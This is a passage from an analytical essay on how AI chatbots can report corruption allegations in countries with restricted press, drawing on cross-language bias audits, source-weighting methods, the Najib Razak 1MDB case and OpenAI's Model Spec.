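Answers in Chinese might favour China because people everywhere may write more kindly about their own country, rather than because of censorship. To help test this, Waight and colleagues' sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. They asked four models political questions about each country, in that language and in English. The local-language answers were more favourable mainly for countries with low scores on the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders compiles. For countries with the freest press, the gap was absent or slightly reversed, whereas national feeling should have made the local-language answers more favourable everywhere. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison, and it was specific to questions about the country itself.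 It is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, including wealth.

The models in the published audits date from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers reran the tests on newer ones. *Cross-National Audit* covers models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between a country's press freedom and how often the local-language answer was more favourable is now −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The rerun left out any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third, so its results describe only the questions it answered in both languages.

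*Model Audit* repeats the Chinese-English comparison on nine newer models, and all nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of all the models tested, yet its gap between languages was small, with the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable in 59% of comparisons. Its English answers already described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", which left little room for the Chinese answers to be more favourable. As *Cross-Model Audit* explains, a comparison between languages can miss a slant present in both.

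Models' answers can also vary by language on a dispute between two other countries. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three current models in 112 languages how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. Scores ran from −100, the most pro-Ukrainian, to 100, the most pro-Russian. The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but the score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Countries whose languages drew less pro-Ukrainian answers also tended to give Ukraine less aid, and their publics tended to view Russia more favorably.

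Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may be responsible, but did not trace the cause. Models' weak grasp of some languages may explain some of the scores nearest zero. A model that only half understands a statement in Sango may rate both sides near the middle, which moves the balance toward zero without any Russian influence. Weak language skills poorly explain the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, because models are trained on plenty of text in both.

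### Whether post-training is the real cause

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, which seems to contradict much of this evidence. They gave seven small models short stories about disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. Before post-training, six of the seven models were fairly close to neutral about China. Post-training then moved six of the seven in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, and all three Western models moved away from China. With so few models, a six-to-one split could be chance, and only Alibaba's Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

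The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem, because each team held constant what the other varied. Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text and gave every copy the same post-training, so they could not have detected its effect. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training and did not alter the pretraining text. Their best evidence against pretraining as the source is that Qwen, which was pretrained mainly on Chinese text, showed no preference for China before post-training. But their stories left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where they expect Chinese developers' preferences to be strongest. A model can also judge an imaginary airspace incident without drawing much on its pretraining text about either country's politics.

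In their audits, Waight and colleagues measured the gap between answers in two languages, while Bladon and Bent's main result is the level of preference in English. Post-training could raise that preference in every language without changing the gap.

When Bladon and Bent switched their prompts from English to Chinese, five of their seven post-trained models moved toward China, which could be chance. The models' small size may explain why this result disagrees with that of Waight and colleagues, who found larger gaps in larger models. The paper's figures show that before post-training, all seven models moved toward China when prompted in Chinese, though most moved only slightly. Bladon and Bent give this little attention, but it is what one would expect if Chinese pretraining text carried some of the slant. Their translations imitated the style of the state news agency Xinhua, which may also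 have contributed.

Research on other kinds of bias also suggests that both pretraining and post-training contribute. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They studied arbitrary preferences, such as naming the monarch whenever asked for a random butterfly. Preferences that survived rewording affected 9.8% of prompts after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of post-training, while those that depended on the exact wording grew from 8.0% to 38.9%. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared three open models with their training data on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation between the models' stances and those in the data was 0.88, and most of the models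 already showed this link before post-training. Neither team studied accusations against governments, but pretraining probably supplies many of the stable leanings, while post-training adds others and can add a strong one, as it did with Qwen.

Telling a model to be neutral is a weak remedy. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its odds of favouring China fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. Retrieval should help more because it gives the model named sources to rely on, provided those sources are sound.

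### What a search brings in

Li and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4o, 720 questions about disputed territories and let them retrieve state media. In one setup, the language of the question determined which country's outlets were retrieved, so a question in Russian retrieved only Russian outlets and a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian ones. In this setup, answers differed most between languages when the models retrieved articles that each country had published in English for foreign readers, so searching in English does not avoid state media.

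In another arrangement, the models retrieved from the state media of every claimant at once. Their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed least often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for a territorial dispute, but the result is still a reason not to assume that combining several one-sided accounts produces an accurate one.

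The choice of search engine also matters. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit from August 2026, tested seven models with 36 questions about Iran in Persian and 12 in English. A model judge scored the answers from 1 (follows the Iranian state's account) through 2 (balanced) to 3 (challenges that account). When all seven models used the same search index, their average scores were nearly identical, between 2.42 and 2.50. When five of them used their own search tools, the range widened to between 2.42 and 2.61.

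The wording of the question had a much larger effect. With the models' own search tools, asking in the government's vocabulary instead of the opposition's lowered the score by 0.67 to 1.08 points, and with the shared index the drop reached 1.5 points for some models. Gazzetta attributes this to the index, which matched the question's vocabulary to sources that used the same words. Gemini searched for only 21% of the Persian questions, compared with 54% of the same questions in English, and users could not tell whether it had searched.

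### Finding and discounting sources

For the flood-barrier question, the chatbot should always run a search, whatever language the user writes in, because nobody can discount an unidentified source in the model's training data. The search should cover the country's own language, English, and any other language whose press follows the country closely, such as a neighbour's. It should use neutral terms like "flood barrier contract" and "invoices", since "smear campaign against the minister" would mostly find the minister's allies and "minister's theft" the minister's enemies. The chatbot should not simply copy such loaded words from the user's question into the search.

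The chatbot then has to establish who controls each outlet. State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used, rates outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. It has a category for private media that a government has captured, since a newspaper owned by a minister's friend may be no freer than the state broadcaster. Web addresses can also mislead. Gazzetta found that models had cited a site that used Human Rights Watch's name but had no connection to it. Another address looked like a counterfeit of Iran International, an exile outlet, but was the outlet's own copy for evading censorship. If the chatbot cannot find out who runs a site, it should treat the operator as unknown and not base a claim on that site alone.

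Copies of one text count as one source. The English-language articles that Li and colleagues analysed for their comparison of Russia and Ukraine included 215,984 from Russian state outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, so a chatbot that weighed accounts by the number of articles would give Russia's about fifty times the weight. Shared sentences are the easiest sign of a common origin, but translation hides them, so the chatbot should also look for the same quotations and the same facts in the same order. Suppose that its search on the flood barrier returns 40 pages:

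| Pages found | Who controls the outlet | Where the content comes from | What the pages count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 local articles denying the theft | The government, or owners who depend on it | One ministry statement | One source for the denial |
| 9 foreign articles about the invoices | Private owners abroad | The foreign newsroom's report | One source for the invoices |
| 4 broadcasts about the invoices | A rival government | The same report | Nothing new |
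| 1 entry in the official contract register | The ministry | The ministry's own records | Good evidence of the contract, its price and the firm |

The denial appears on 26 pages and the allegation on 13, but each traces back to a single source. If one of the nine foreign papers had checked the invoices itself, for instance with a bank, its article would count as a separate source. The last row shows why the chatbot should not simply exclude everything the state publishes. The ministry has an interest in denying a theft but no obvious reason to invent a contract with the minister's brother-in-law.

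A chatbot should give almost no weight to local media silence where reporting leads to prosecution. To use made-up numbers, suppose a free press would follow up a true accusation of theft 80% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. Silence is then 3.5 times as likely if the accusation is false, so a reader who started at even odds should lower the probability of theft to about 22%. Now suppose that in a country where editors face charges, the press would follow up a true accusation 5% of the time and a false one 2% of the time. Silence is almost equally likely either way, so the probability falls only to about 49%. Because it still falls slightly, silence is not evidence of guilt. Silence in the foreign press may not mean much either, since few foreign newsrooms have a reporter in a small country.

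Finally, the answer should have the same substance in every language, unless a law that binds the provider prevents it. The chatbot can make one list of facts, with a source for each, and write from it in the language the user chose. The wording still needs care. In the articles that Li and colleagues collected, Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed" it. If the press in the invented country always calls the invoices "the forged papers", a chatbot writing in that language may adopt the phrase because it sounds natural. The versions can differ in their details, since a foreign reader may need an explanation of what the anti-corruption office is, but all of them should include the invoices, the denial and the closed file. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because a list built from slanted sources would give every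 user the same slant.

### Whether the discount imports a foreign bias

A reader in the invented country might object that this procedure silences local media and lets foreigners tell the story. Gazzetta's audit offers evidence for this worry. When the models shared one search index, between 31% and 33% of each model's citations went to outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda, and fewer than 16% went to Iranian state, state-linked or licensed media. With the models' own search tools, the foreign-funded share was 7% to 10%. Answers in English are not a neutral standard either, since post-training moved some Western models away from China. A chatbot that ignored local outlets and trusted everyone else could repeat a rival government's views.

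The procedure avoids some of this because it discounts outlets for their dependence on an interested party, whatever their nationality. The rival government's broadcaster in the table gets the same treatment as the local press. Outlets that a government funds but does not control are harder to classify. Gazzetta goes by funding and counts BBC Persian as foreign-state-funded, while Li and colleagues put the United Kingdom's state media in the independent group. Both descriptions can be correct. For the flood-barrier question, it matters more whether the funder can dictate or block a story and whether it would gain from the minister's fall. If the funder has a stake but no control over the content, the chatbot need only mention the funding. If it does control the content, the chatbot should treat the outlet as that government's voice. These labels also need a date because they can change. In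 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US agency responsible for Voice of America from the independent group to the controlled one.

Local knowledge also exists outside the official press. Engineers, bereaved families and reporters in exile may know more about the barrier than any foreign correspondent. A chatbot will probably have to search for their accounts deliberately, because Gazzetta found that models cited independent diaspora outlets far less often than the Persian services of foreign governments. Exiles may hold grudges against the minister, so the questions about funding and control apply to them too.

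Counting 26 copies of the denial as one source also does not make the invoices more likely to be genuine, and the chatbot should still include the minister's denial. The objection is still partly valid when the only source for the accusation is one newsroom abroad. The chatbot should then write that the accusation rests on documents from that newsroom, and that reporters inside the country could not freely check them.

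## Stating each claim by its source and legal status

A chatbot can identify the source of each claim and still mislead users through its wording. It could summarize the same nine articles as "the minister stole the money", "the minister allegedly stole the money" or "a newsroom abroad has published invoices that show 60 million dollars going to a shell company". Only the last includes the source of the claim and the evidence for it.

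The Associated Press stylebook, which many English-language newspapers follow, tells reporters who use "alleged" to specify where the allegation comes from. The Guardian's style guide reserves "refute" for disproving something, so a minister who only calls an accusation false has denied it rather than refuted it. Wikipedia's style manual recommends neutral verbs such as "said", because "revealed" implies that a statement is true and "claimed" hints that it is doubtful. A summary that uses "revealed" for a newsroom and "claimed" for a minister therefore favours the newsroom before presenting any evidence.

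Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living people is stricter than its general rules. Editors must immediately remove any contentious claim about a living person that is poorly sourced. They may include a well-documented allegation against a public figure, even one the person dislikes, but they must call it an allegation and report any denial. If they cannot find multiple reliable sources, they should leave it out. The flood-barrier invoices might fail that test, since all nine articles repeat one newsroom's report. An encyclopedia can wait until somebody else has checked the documents, but a chatbot's user has already heard about the theft, so the chatbot does better to mention the invoices and add that nobody else has verified them.

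### What a summary may state at each stage

The table covers nine stages an allegation can reach. In the last two columns, "stronger" and "weaker" refer to the case against the accused.

| Status | What a summary may state as fact | What it must attribute | Wording that makes the case look stronger than it is | Wording that makes it look weaker than it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rumour | At most, that people are repeating it and that the chatbot found no source | All of its content | "reportedly", "it is well known that" | "debunked", if nobody has checked |
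| Published allegation | Who published it, when, and what evidence they gave | The wrongdoing, and whether any documents are genuine | "revealed", "exposed" | "baseless", "internet gossip" |
| Formal complaint | Who filed it, and with which body | Everything in the complaint | "faces charges" | "critics grumbled" |
| Investigation | Which body opened it, and into what | What the investigators suspect | "implicated" | "routine questions" |
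| Charge | Which offence prosecutors charged, and when | The prosecutors' account of events | "caught", "guilty" | "critics accuse" |
| Conviction | Which court convicted, of which offence, with what sentence | The underlying conduct, if there is good reason to doubt the court | A graver offence or a larger sum than the court found | "alleged" |
| Conviction under appeal | The same, and that an appeal is pending | Each side's arguments on appeal | "final" | "accused", as if no court had ruled |
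| Acquittal | Which court acquitted, and on which charges | Any claim that the accuser lied | "escaped justice", "got off" | "proved innocent" |
| Case closed without reasons | Which body closed it, when, and that it gave no reasons | Any explanation of why | "buried", "covered up" | "cleared", "found no evidence" |

One claim can have two statuses. The theft claim in the flood-barrier case is a published allegation and also the subject of a closed file, and the summary should mention both. The claim that missing money made the barrier fail has none of the statuses in the table, because nobody in the case has made it. A chatbot that mentions the invoices and the 41 deaths in one sentence can easily make that claim look like part of the newsroom's report.

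Filing a formal complaint does not make an accusation any better supported, although the term sounds weighty. In many countries anyone can file one, including a minister's rivals.

Translation can also change a claim's status. German has a verb form for reported speech, and Turkish has a past-tense ending that can mark hearsay. A literal English translation may lose these markers, turning "is said to have taken the money" into "took the money". A chatbot that searches in several languages should note each claim's status before translating it.

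### When prosecutors answer to the accused

A prosecutor's decision not to charge a minister is some evidence of innocence if the prosecutor was free to bring charges. It is much weaker evidence if the minister can have the prosecutor dismissed, because the prosecutor would probably close the case even if the minister were guilty. A threatened newspaper's silence is weak evidence for the same reason. The chatbot should still use the wording in the table, but it should add any sourced fact about the prosecutor's independence, such as who appoints the head of the office.

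Prosecutors who depend on a minister have strong reasons not to charge that minister, so a charge would be surprising. The evidence may have become too strong to ignore, or the minister may have lost a power struggle and former allies may be using the corruption law against the minister. Charging the minister's critics carries little risk for the same prosecutors, so such a charge is weak evidence against the critics. "Prosecutors have charged the editor" and "prosecutors have charged the minister" report the same legal status, but they should change a reader's opinion by very different amounts.

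### Testing a clearance or a conviction

The weight an official finding deserves depends partly on whether the body published its reasons. An office may close a file because the evidence is weak, because the time limit for prosecution has passed or because the minister has immunity, and only weak evidence bears on guilt. If the office doesn't publish its reasons, an outsider can't tell which one applied.

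A body's independence is harder to assess from outside, but it helps to ask who could dismiss the decision-makers and who gained from the decision. A ruling deserves more trust when it goes against the interests of whoever controls the body that issued it.

Even honest investigators have not really tested the accusation if they never saw the shell company's bank records. Similarly, how well a trial tests an accusation depends on whether the defence could see the evidence, challenge it and call its own witnesses.

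Courts and auditors abroad may also have examined the same facts. Their findings count for more than a lawsuit filed there, which contains only one side's allegations. But a foreign court that relied on the same leaked invoices has added a judgment without new evidence, and foreign governments can have their own interests.

Adding up the answers as points would be a mistake, because missing reasons alone can make a clearance almost worthless, as in the flood-barrier case, and even a controlled court can write a long, well-organised judgment.

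The same questions apply when the convicted person opposes the government. In July 2013 a court in the Russian city of Kirov convicted the opposition politician Alexei Navalny of embezzling timber from a state company. In February 2016 the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings then bound Russia, found that the trial had been unfair and that the Russian courts had applied the law arbitrarily. A retrial in 2017 ended in another conviction. A careful summary would be "A Russian court convicted Navalny of embezzlement in 2013, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that the trial had been unfair." This reports the conviction without calling him an embezzler or declaring him innocent.

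Opposition politicians can also steal, and an unfair government sometimes prosecutes someone who is guilty. If a conviction holds up under these questions, the chatbot should report it as plainly as it would report a minister's conviction.

Wikipedia's policy is a poor guide here. Its contributors presume an accused person innocent until a court convicts them, which works well where courts are trustworthy. In the invented country, that rule would protect the minister, whom no court is likely to convict, but would stop protecting the editor as soon as a compliant judge convicted them.

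### Najib Razak and the 1MDB fund

A real case shows how the right sentence changes over time. 1Malaysia Development Berhad, or 1MDB, is a state investment fund that Najib Razak co-founded in 2009 while he was Malaysia's prime minister. In February 2015 the website Sarawak Report published documents about one of the fund's deals, and in July the Wall Street Journal reported on money in Najib's own accounts. A careful summary could have used these sentences, relying only on what was public on each date:

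| Date of the summary | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| 3 July 2015 | "The Wall Street Journal reports that Malaysian investigators traced nearly $700 million to accounts they believe are Najib's. He denies taking money for personal gain, and nobody has charged him." |
| 26 January 2016 | "Malaysia's attorney general, who took office in July after the government removed his predecessor, closed the case today. He said that $681 million in Najib's accounts was a gift from the Saudi royal family and that he had found no crime." |
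| 20 July 2016 | "The US Justice Department sued today to seize more than $1 billion in assets that it says came from money stolen from 1MDB. It alleges that $681 million went to an unnamed official whose description fits Najib. No court has ruled on this." |
| 28 July 2020 | "The Kuala Lumpur High Court convicted Najib today on seven charges over 42 million ringgit (about $10 million) from SRC International, a former 1MDB subsidiary. He denies wrongdoing and plans to appeal." |
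| 23 August 2022 | "Malaysia's highest court upheld Najib's SRC conviction today, and he began a 12-year sentence. A separate trial over 1MDB's own money continues." |
| December 2025 | "The High Court has convicted Najib in the 1MDB trial of abuse of power and money laundering and sentenced him to another 15 years. He denies wrongdoing and can appeal." |
| 2 December 2026 | "Najib is under house arrest for the SRC conviction, after two royal pardons eased his punishment. He is appealing against the 2025 conviction, and a court today gave him 90 more days to file his petition." |

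In the July 2015 sentence, a newspaper reported what investigators believed about some accounts. "Najib received $700 million" leaves out both the newspaper and the investigators, so it presents their belief as fact. The government responded to the reporting that month by blocking Sarawak Report and suspending two newspapers, so the lack of follow-up in the local press was little evidence against the allegation.

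Saying in January 2016 that Malaysia's attorney general had "cleared" Prime Minister Najib Razak was literally correct, but it made the matter sound settled. The attorney general gave his reasons at a press conference and said that Najib had returned most of the money, but he did not publish evidence that would let an outsider confirm the money was a gift. His predecessor had lost the post, officially for health reasons, while helping to lead an investigation into 1MDB. Three days after the clearance, Swiss prosecutors announced signs that about $4 billion had gone missing from Malaysian state companies.

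The American lawsuit of July 2016 was a civil forfeiture case, an action against property rather than a criminal charge against a person, so it would have been false to say "The US has charged Najib". The complaint referred only to "Malaysian Official 1". In September, a Malaysian minister confirmed to the BBC that this was Najib. Before then, a summary could say that the description matched Najib but had to make clear that the Justice Department had not named him.

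Many later errors come from merging Najib's two criminal cases. Malaysiakini's *Najib gets house arrest* (2026) lists one count of abuse of power, three of criminal breach of trust and three of money laundering in the 2020 conviction. "A court convicted Najib in 2022 of stealing billions from 1MDB" gets that conviction's year, offence, sum and company wrong. The Straits Times' *Malaysia court denies ex-PM Najib Razak’s request to suspend 15-year jail term* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes to US investigators the estimate that about $4.5 billion left the fund and that more than $1 billion reached accounts linked to Najib. Winnipeg Free Press' *Malaysian court dismisses former leader’s bid to delay graft sentence* (2026) puts the sum in the 2025 conviction at just over $700 million. A summary can state what the court convicted him of, but should attribute the larger estimate to the investigators.

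The Reuters report names the offences in the 2025 case but not the number of charges. A chatbot could take that number from a Tamil-language article that Malaysiakini published in October 2026, which lists four charges of abuse of power and 21 of money laundering.

Najib has also won in court. In March 2023 the High Court acquitted him of tampering with an audit report on 1MDB. In November 2024 it halted another case with a "discharge not amounting to an acquittal", which in Malaysia lets prosecutors bring the charges again. "Courts have found Najib guilty in the 1MDB affair" is true but omits these outcomes. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors in cases like this should explain outcomes that seem to contradict each other when neither overrules the other.

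### How much the Malaysian convictions are worth

The dates make it less likely that Najib's successors arranged his conviction, even though it came after he lost power. His own party, UMNO, was part of the government when the High Court convicted him in 2020, and an UMNO prime minister led the country when the Federal Court upheld the conviction in 2022. Both courts therefore ruled against the interests of a governing party. Supporting evidence also came from the United States, where Goldman Sachs's Malaysian subsidiary pleaded guilty in October 2020 to conspiring to bribe officials for 1MDB's business. That plea concerned the wider scheme and did not establish Najib's guilt on the SRC charges.

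Najib's side can argue that he didn't get a fair hearing. In August 2022, the Federal Court refused to give his new lawyers more time to prepare. When five judges reviewed the ruling in March 2023, four let it stand, but one would have acquitted him because of that refusal. The conviction still looks well founded, but a long summary should mention the dissent.

The 2022 ruling does not justify trusting every Malaysian ruling. In February 2015 the same Federal Court upheld a sodomy conviction against Anwar Ibrahim, who led the opposition to Najib's government and called the case a fabrication. That ruling removed the government's main rival from politics, whereas the 2022 ruling hurt the party in power. Anwar received a royal pardon in 2018 and is now prime minister. A chatbot has to assess each finding individually, because a single label for Malaysia's courts would misdescribe at least one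 of these cases.

### Dating the summary

Najib's status changed several times in the autumn of 2026. In September the king granted a second pardon that would let him serve the rest of the SRC sentence at home if he paid a fine. On the afternoon of 6 November, CNA ran the headline *Malaysian ex-PM Najib leaves jail for house arrest after paying fine* (2026), but people had only seen him leave the prison compound in a silver car. Mustafa (2026), in *Najib pays $15.7 million fine, but his road home hits legal roadblock*, reported that the attorney general's office had suspended the transfer and that, according to local media, the car had apparently taken him to a hospital. That night AsiaOne's *Najib back in prison after AGC calls for deferring house arrest* (2026) described "a vehicle believed to be carrying" him back to prison, a good example of reporting only what somebody saw.

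He did go home four days later, after a new court order, as AsiaOne's *Najib arrives at Taman Duta residence to begin his house arrest* (2026) reported. A chatbot that relied on the first headline would have been wrong on 7 November, and its answer would have become correct on 11 November only because the situation had changed.

More changes are likely. Free Malaysia Today's *Najib peroleh lanjutan 90 hari untuk fail petisyen rayuan kes 1MDB* (2026) reports the latest extension, which gives Najib 90 more days to file his petition of appeal in the 1MDB case. The Malaysian Bar, the lawyers' professional body, wants to challenge the earlier pardon that halved his SRC sentence, and the next ruling is due on 7 January, according to The Star's *Jan 7 set for decision on Malaysian Bar's appeal over Najib's sentence* (2026). A summary should therefore date each finding and its newest source, and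 write "as of 2 December 2026" instead of "currently", because someone may read a saved copy months later.

Training data go out of date in the same way. A model whose data end in October 2025 would report one conviction for Najib, and one whose data end in October 2026 would report that he is in prison. Searching helps, but an ordinary search may return mostly old pages, because an arrest often gets more coverage than a later acquittal. The chatbot should search separately for the outcome, with words such as "appeal", "acquitted" and "withdrawn". If it cannot search, it should tell the user when its training data end and that the case may have changed since then.

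### An allegation that collapsed

The 1MDB case is useful for practising how to word allegations because courts eventually ruled on it. That also makes it a bad guide to how often allegations are true, since someone who learned only from this case might conclude that leaks are reliable and denials are unreliable.

By contrast, the allegations that London police investigated in Operation Midland turned out to be false. In 2014 Carl Beech, whom the press called "Nick", told police that a group of powerful men had abused children and murdered three boys decades earlier. He accused, among others, Leon Brittan, a former home secretary, and Lord Bramall, a former head of the armed forces. That December a senior detective publicly called his account "credible and true". Brittan died in January 2015, and police searched Bramall's home that March. They closed the investigation a year later without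 charging anyone, and a retired judge's review then found serious failings in their work. In July 2019 a jury convicted Beech of perverting the course of justice and fraud.

In December 2014, a careful summary would have been "Police are investigating one man's account of abuse and murder by powerful men. A detective has called it 'credible and true', but police have charged nobody and published no evidence." The warning signs were the lack of published evidence and the reliance on one accuser. Checking only whether the police were independent would not have helped, since they did not answer to the men they were investigating.

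Two cases cannot show how often such allegations are true. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list allegations before anyone knew the outcome and then follow all of them. Even then, many outcomes would be missing in restrictive jurisdictions, where many allegations never reach a body that could settle them credibly. A chatbot therefore has no sound basis for telling a user that accusations like the one against the flood-barrier minister are usually true or usually false.

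### Links and names

Each claim should have its own link beside it, so that the user can check the claim without reading ten articles. The best page to link is usually the one closest to the event. For the flood barrier, that means the newsroom's original report for the invoices and the ministry's statement for the denial. Court documents are good evidence of what a court decided, but they are easy to misread. Wikipedia tells its editors not to use trial records to support claims about living people. A chatbot can reduce the risk of misreading by linking both the judgment and a reliable news report about it.

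A claim with a reputable link can still be wrong. ABC News' *Malaysian high court clears final hurdle for former Prime Minister Najib's transfer* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the Kuala Lumpur High Court upheld Najib's conviction in August 2022. Malaysiakini names the Federal Court instead, and The Straits Times also refers to the country's top court. A chatbot that copied the Associated Press version would repeat the error. Comparing two or three independent reports catches errors of this kind, and the check is most important for court names, dates and sums.

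Private individuals need more protection than ministers. Wikipedia asks editors to seriously consider leaving out any claim that someone who is not a public figure committed a crime, unless a court has convicted them. In 2021 the Associated Press stopped naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes, partly because the names stayed online and it rarely reported how the cases ended.

The flood-barrier affair probably involves several such people. A clerk may have signed the invoices, and the shell company may have a director who lent it their name for a small fee. Neither name helps establish whether the minister stole the money. The brother-in-law is a harder case because he owns a firm that received 240 million dollars of public money. His relationship to the minister is essential, but "a firm owned by the minister's brother-in-law" conveys it without his name. If the user asks who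 owns the firm, the chatbot can name him from the official contract register, as long as it doesn't present ownership as evidence of theft. It should also check that it has the right person, since it can easily implicate someone else with the same name.

### Three sentences about the flood barrier

| Bad sentence | What is wrong with it | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Leaked invoices reveal that the minister stole 60 million dollars." | It treats the invoices as genuine and the theft as proven | "A newsroom abroad has published leaked invoices that, if genuine, show 60 million dollars going to a shell company. The minister denies wrongdoing." |
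| "The anti-corruption office investigated the minister and found no evidence of theft." | Nobody outside the office knows what it examined or found | "The anti-corruption office closed its file after three weeks without giving reasons." |
| "Corruption at the ministry cost 41 people their lives." | It assumes both the theft and its effect on the barrier | "The barrier failed and 41 people died. The sources found so far do not establish why it failed." |

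Adding "allegedly" would not fix the first sentence. "The minister allegedly stole 60 million dollars" still doesn't tell the user who alleges it, and it goes further than the invoices, which concern payments to a company. To prove theft by the minister, someone would also have to show that the company did no real work and that the minister took part or benefited. The rewrite lets the user see that the invoices alone don't establish this.

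The second rewrite includes no finding because the office has not published one. "Investigated" would be unsupported, because an office can open a file and close it three weeks later without interviewing anyone. "Refused to investigate" would also be unsupported.

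## Weighing the government's account against its critics'

A summary can favour one side even when every claim in it is worded correctly, through what it includes and how much room it gives each account. People who want to prevent this usually ask for neutrality, but they use the word in at least three senses, and each sense leads to a different summary of the flood-barrier affair.

### Three meanings of neutrality

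Neutrality can mean equal space, where the minister and the critics get about the same number of words. It can also mean weight proportional to the evidence, where the better-supported account gets more room, or equal standards across countries, where the chatbot treats this minister as it would any other minister facing similar evidence. The last row of the table uses a hypothetical case in which the chatbot reuses wording from its earlier summary of a similar leak in a permissive jurisdiction.

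| Meaning | Resulting summary | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal space | "Critics say the minister stole flood-barrier money. The minister says this is false." | The user never learns that there are invoices |
| Weight in proportion to evidence | "Leaked invoices, which nobody else has verified, show 60 million dollars going to a shell company. They do not show that the minister took any of it. The minister denies wrongdoing." | The chatbot may misjudge the evidence |
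| Equal standards across countries | "Leaked documents raise questions about payments under the contract. The minister denies wrongdoing, and no independent body has ruled." | The wording may be equally vague everywhere |

Applying the same standards to every government isn't enough to produce a good summary, since a chatbot could do so by giving every government the last word. Equal standards work better as a check on a summary that weighs the evidence. Giving each side equal space suits questions of value, such as whether a minister should resign, because people who agree about the facts can still disagree on the answer.

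Another way to be fair to both sides, proposed by Stray (2025) in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, is to survey people on each side of a controversy about whether an answer fairly includes their view. The best answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

Stray's rule works badly when one side objects to the evidence itself. Suppose that 80% of the minister's critics and 20% of the minister's supporters approve of an answer that includes the invoices, while 30% of each group approve of one without them. The rule selects the answer without the invoices. The supporters can therefore remove the main evidence by disapproving of any answer that mentions it. A survey in the invented country would also be unreliable, because people might be afraid to call an answer fair if it embarrassed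 a minister. Stray had democratic debate in mind and accepts that the method won't always give an ideal result.

### OpenAI's rule on objectivity

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a rule called "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources. On most moral questions, it should give context without taking a stance. When a topic has several perspectives, it should present the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

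Acceptance and evidence can conflict in a restrictive jurisdiction. In the flood-barrier search, the denial looks widely accepted because 26 pages repeat one ministry statement, and few people in the country can safely say publicly that they believe the invoices. The rule doesn't specify which criterion takes priority. A chatbot should give acceptance little weight wherever the authorities punish people for expressing the opposing view.

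Other parts of the document are clearer. The model should not steer users through selective emphasis or omission, and by default it should not withhold information that would materially change their understanding. A guideline called "No topic is off limits" treats refusing to discuss a polarizing event as a kind of agenda, because the refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. In its example, a good answer to a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions the censorship in China, while an answer about the square's history as a landmark violates the guideline. Under these passages, a summary of the flood barrier allegations would have to include the invoices, the denial and the unexplained closing of the file.

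The massacre, however, is an established event. The examples under the objectivity rule cover topics such as dog adoption, taxes and affirmative action. None shows the model handling an unproved accusation against a named official.

Users and developers can also explicitly override the rule. In one of the document's examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A pro-government newspaper could likewise build a chatbot that takes the minister's side. The rule is stricter for ChatGPT itself, and OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies it to localized versions too.

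On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The comparison in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) shows that "Be honest and transparent" is now one of the five main headings, and that "Seek the truth together", the chapter that had contained the objectivity rule, is no longer a heading. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one.

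The ban on inferring a perspective matters for the flood-barrier question. Someone who asks "How much did that thief take?" has revealed an opinion but hasn't asked for a one-sided answer, and should get the same evidence as the minister's admirers. Chatbots may become more prone to pleasing users as they remember more of each user's earlier conversations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* relies on the model's good judgment in situations that the instructions don't cover, and the flood-barrier question may well be one of them.

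### What other providers have written

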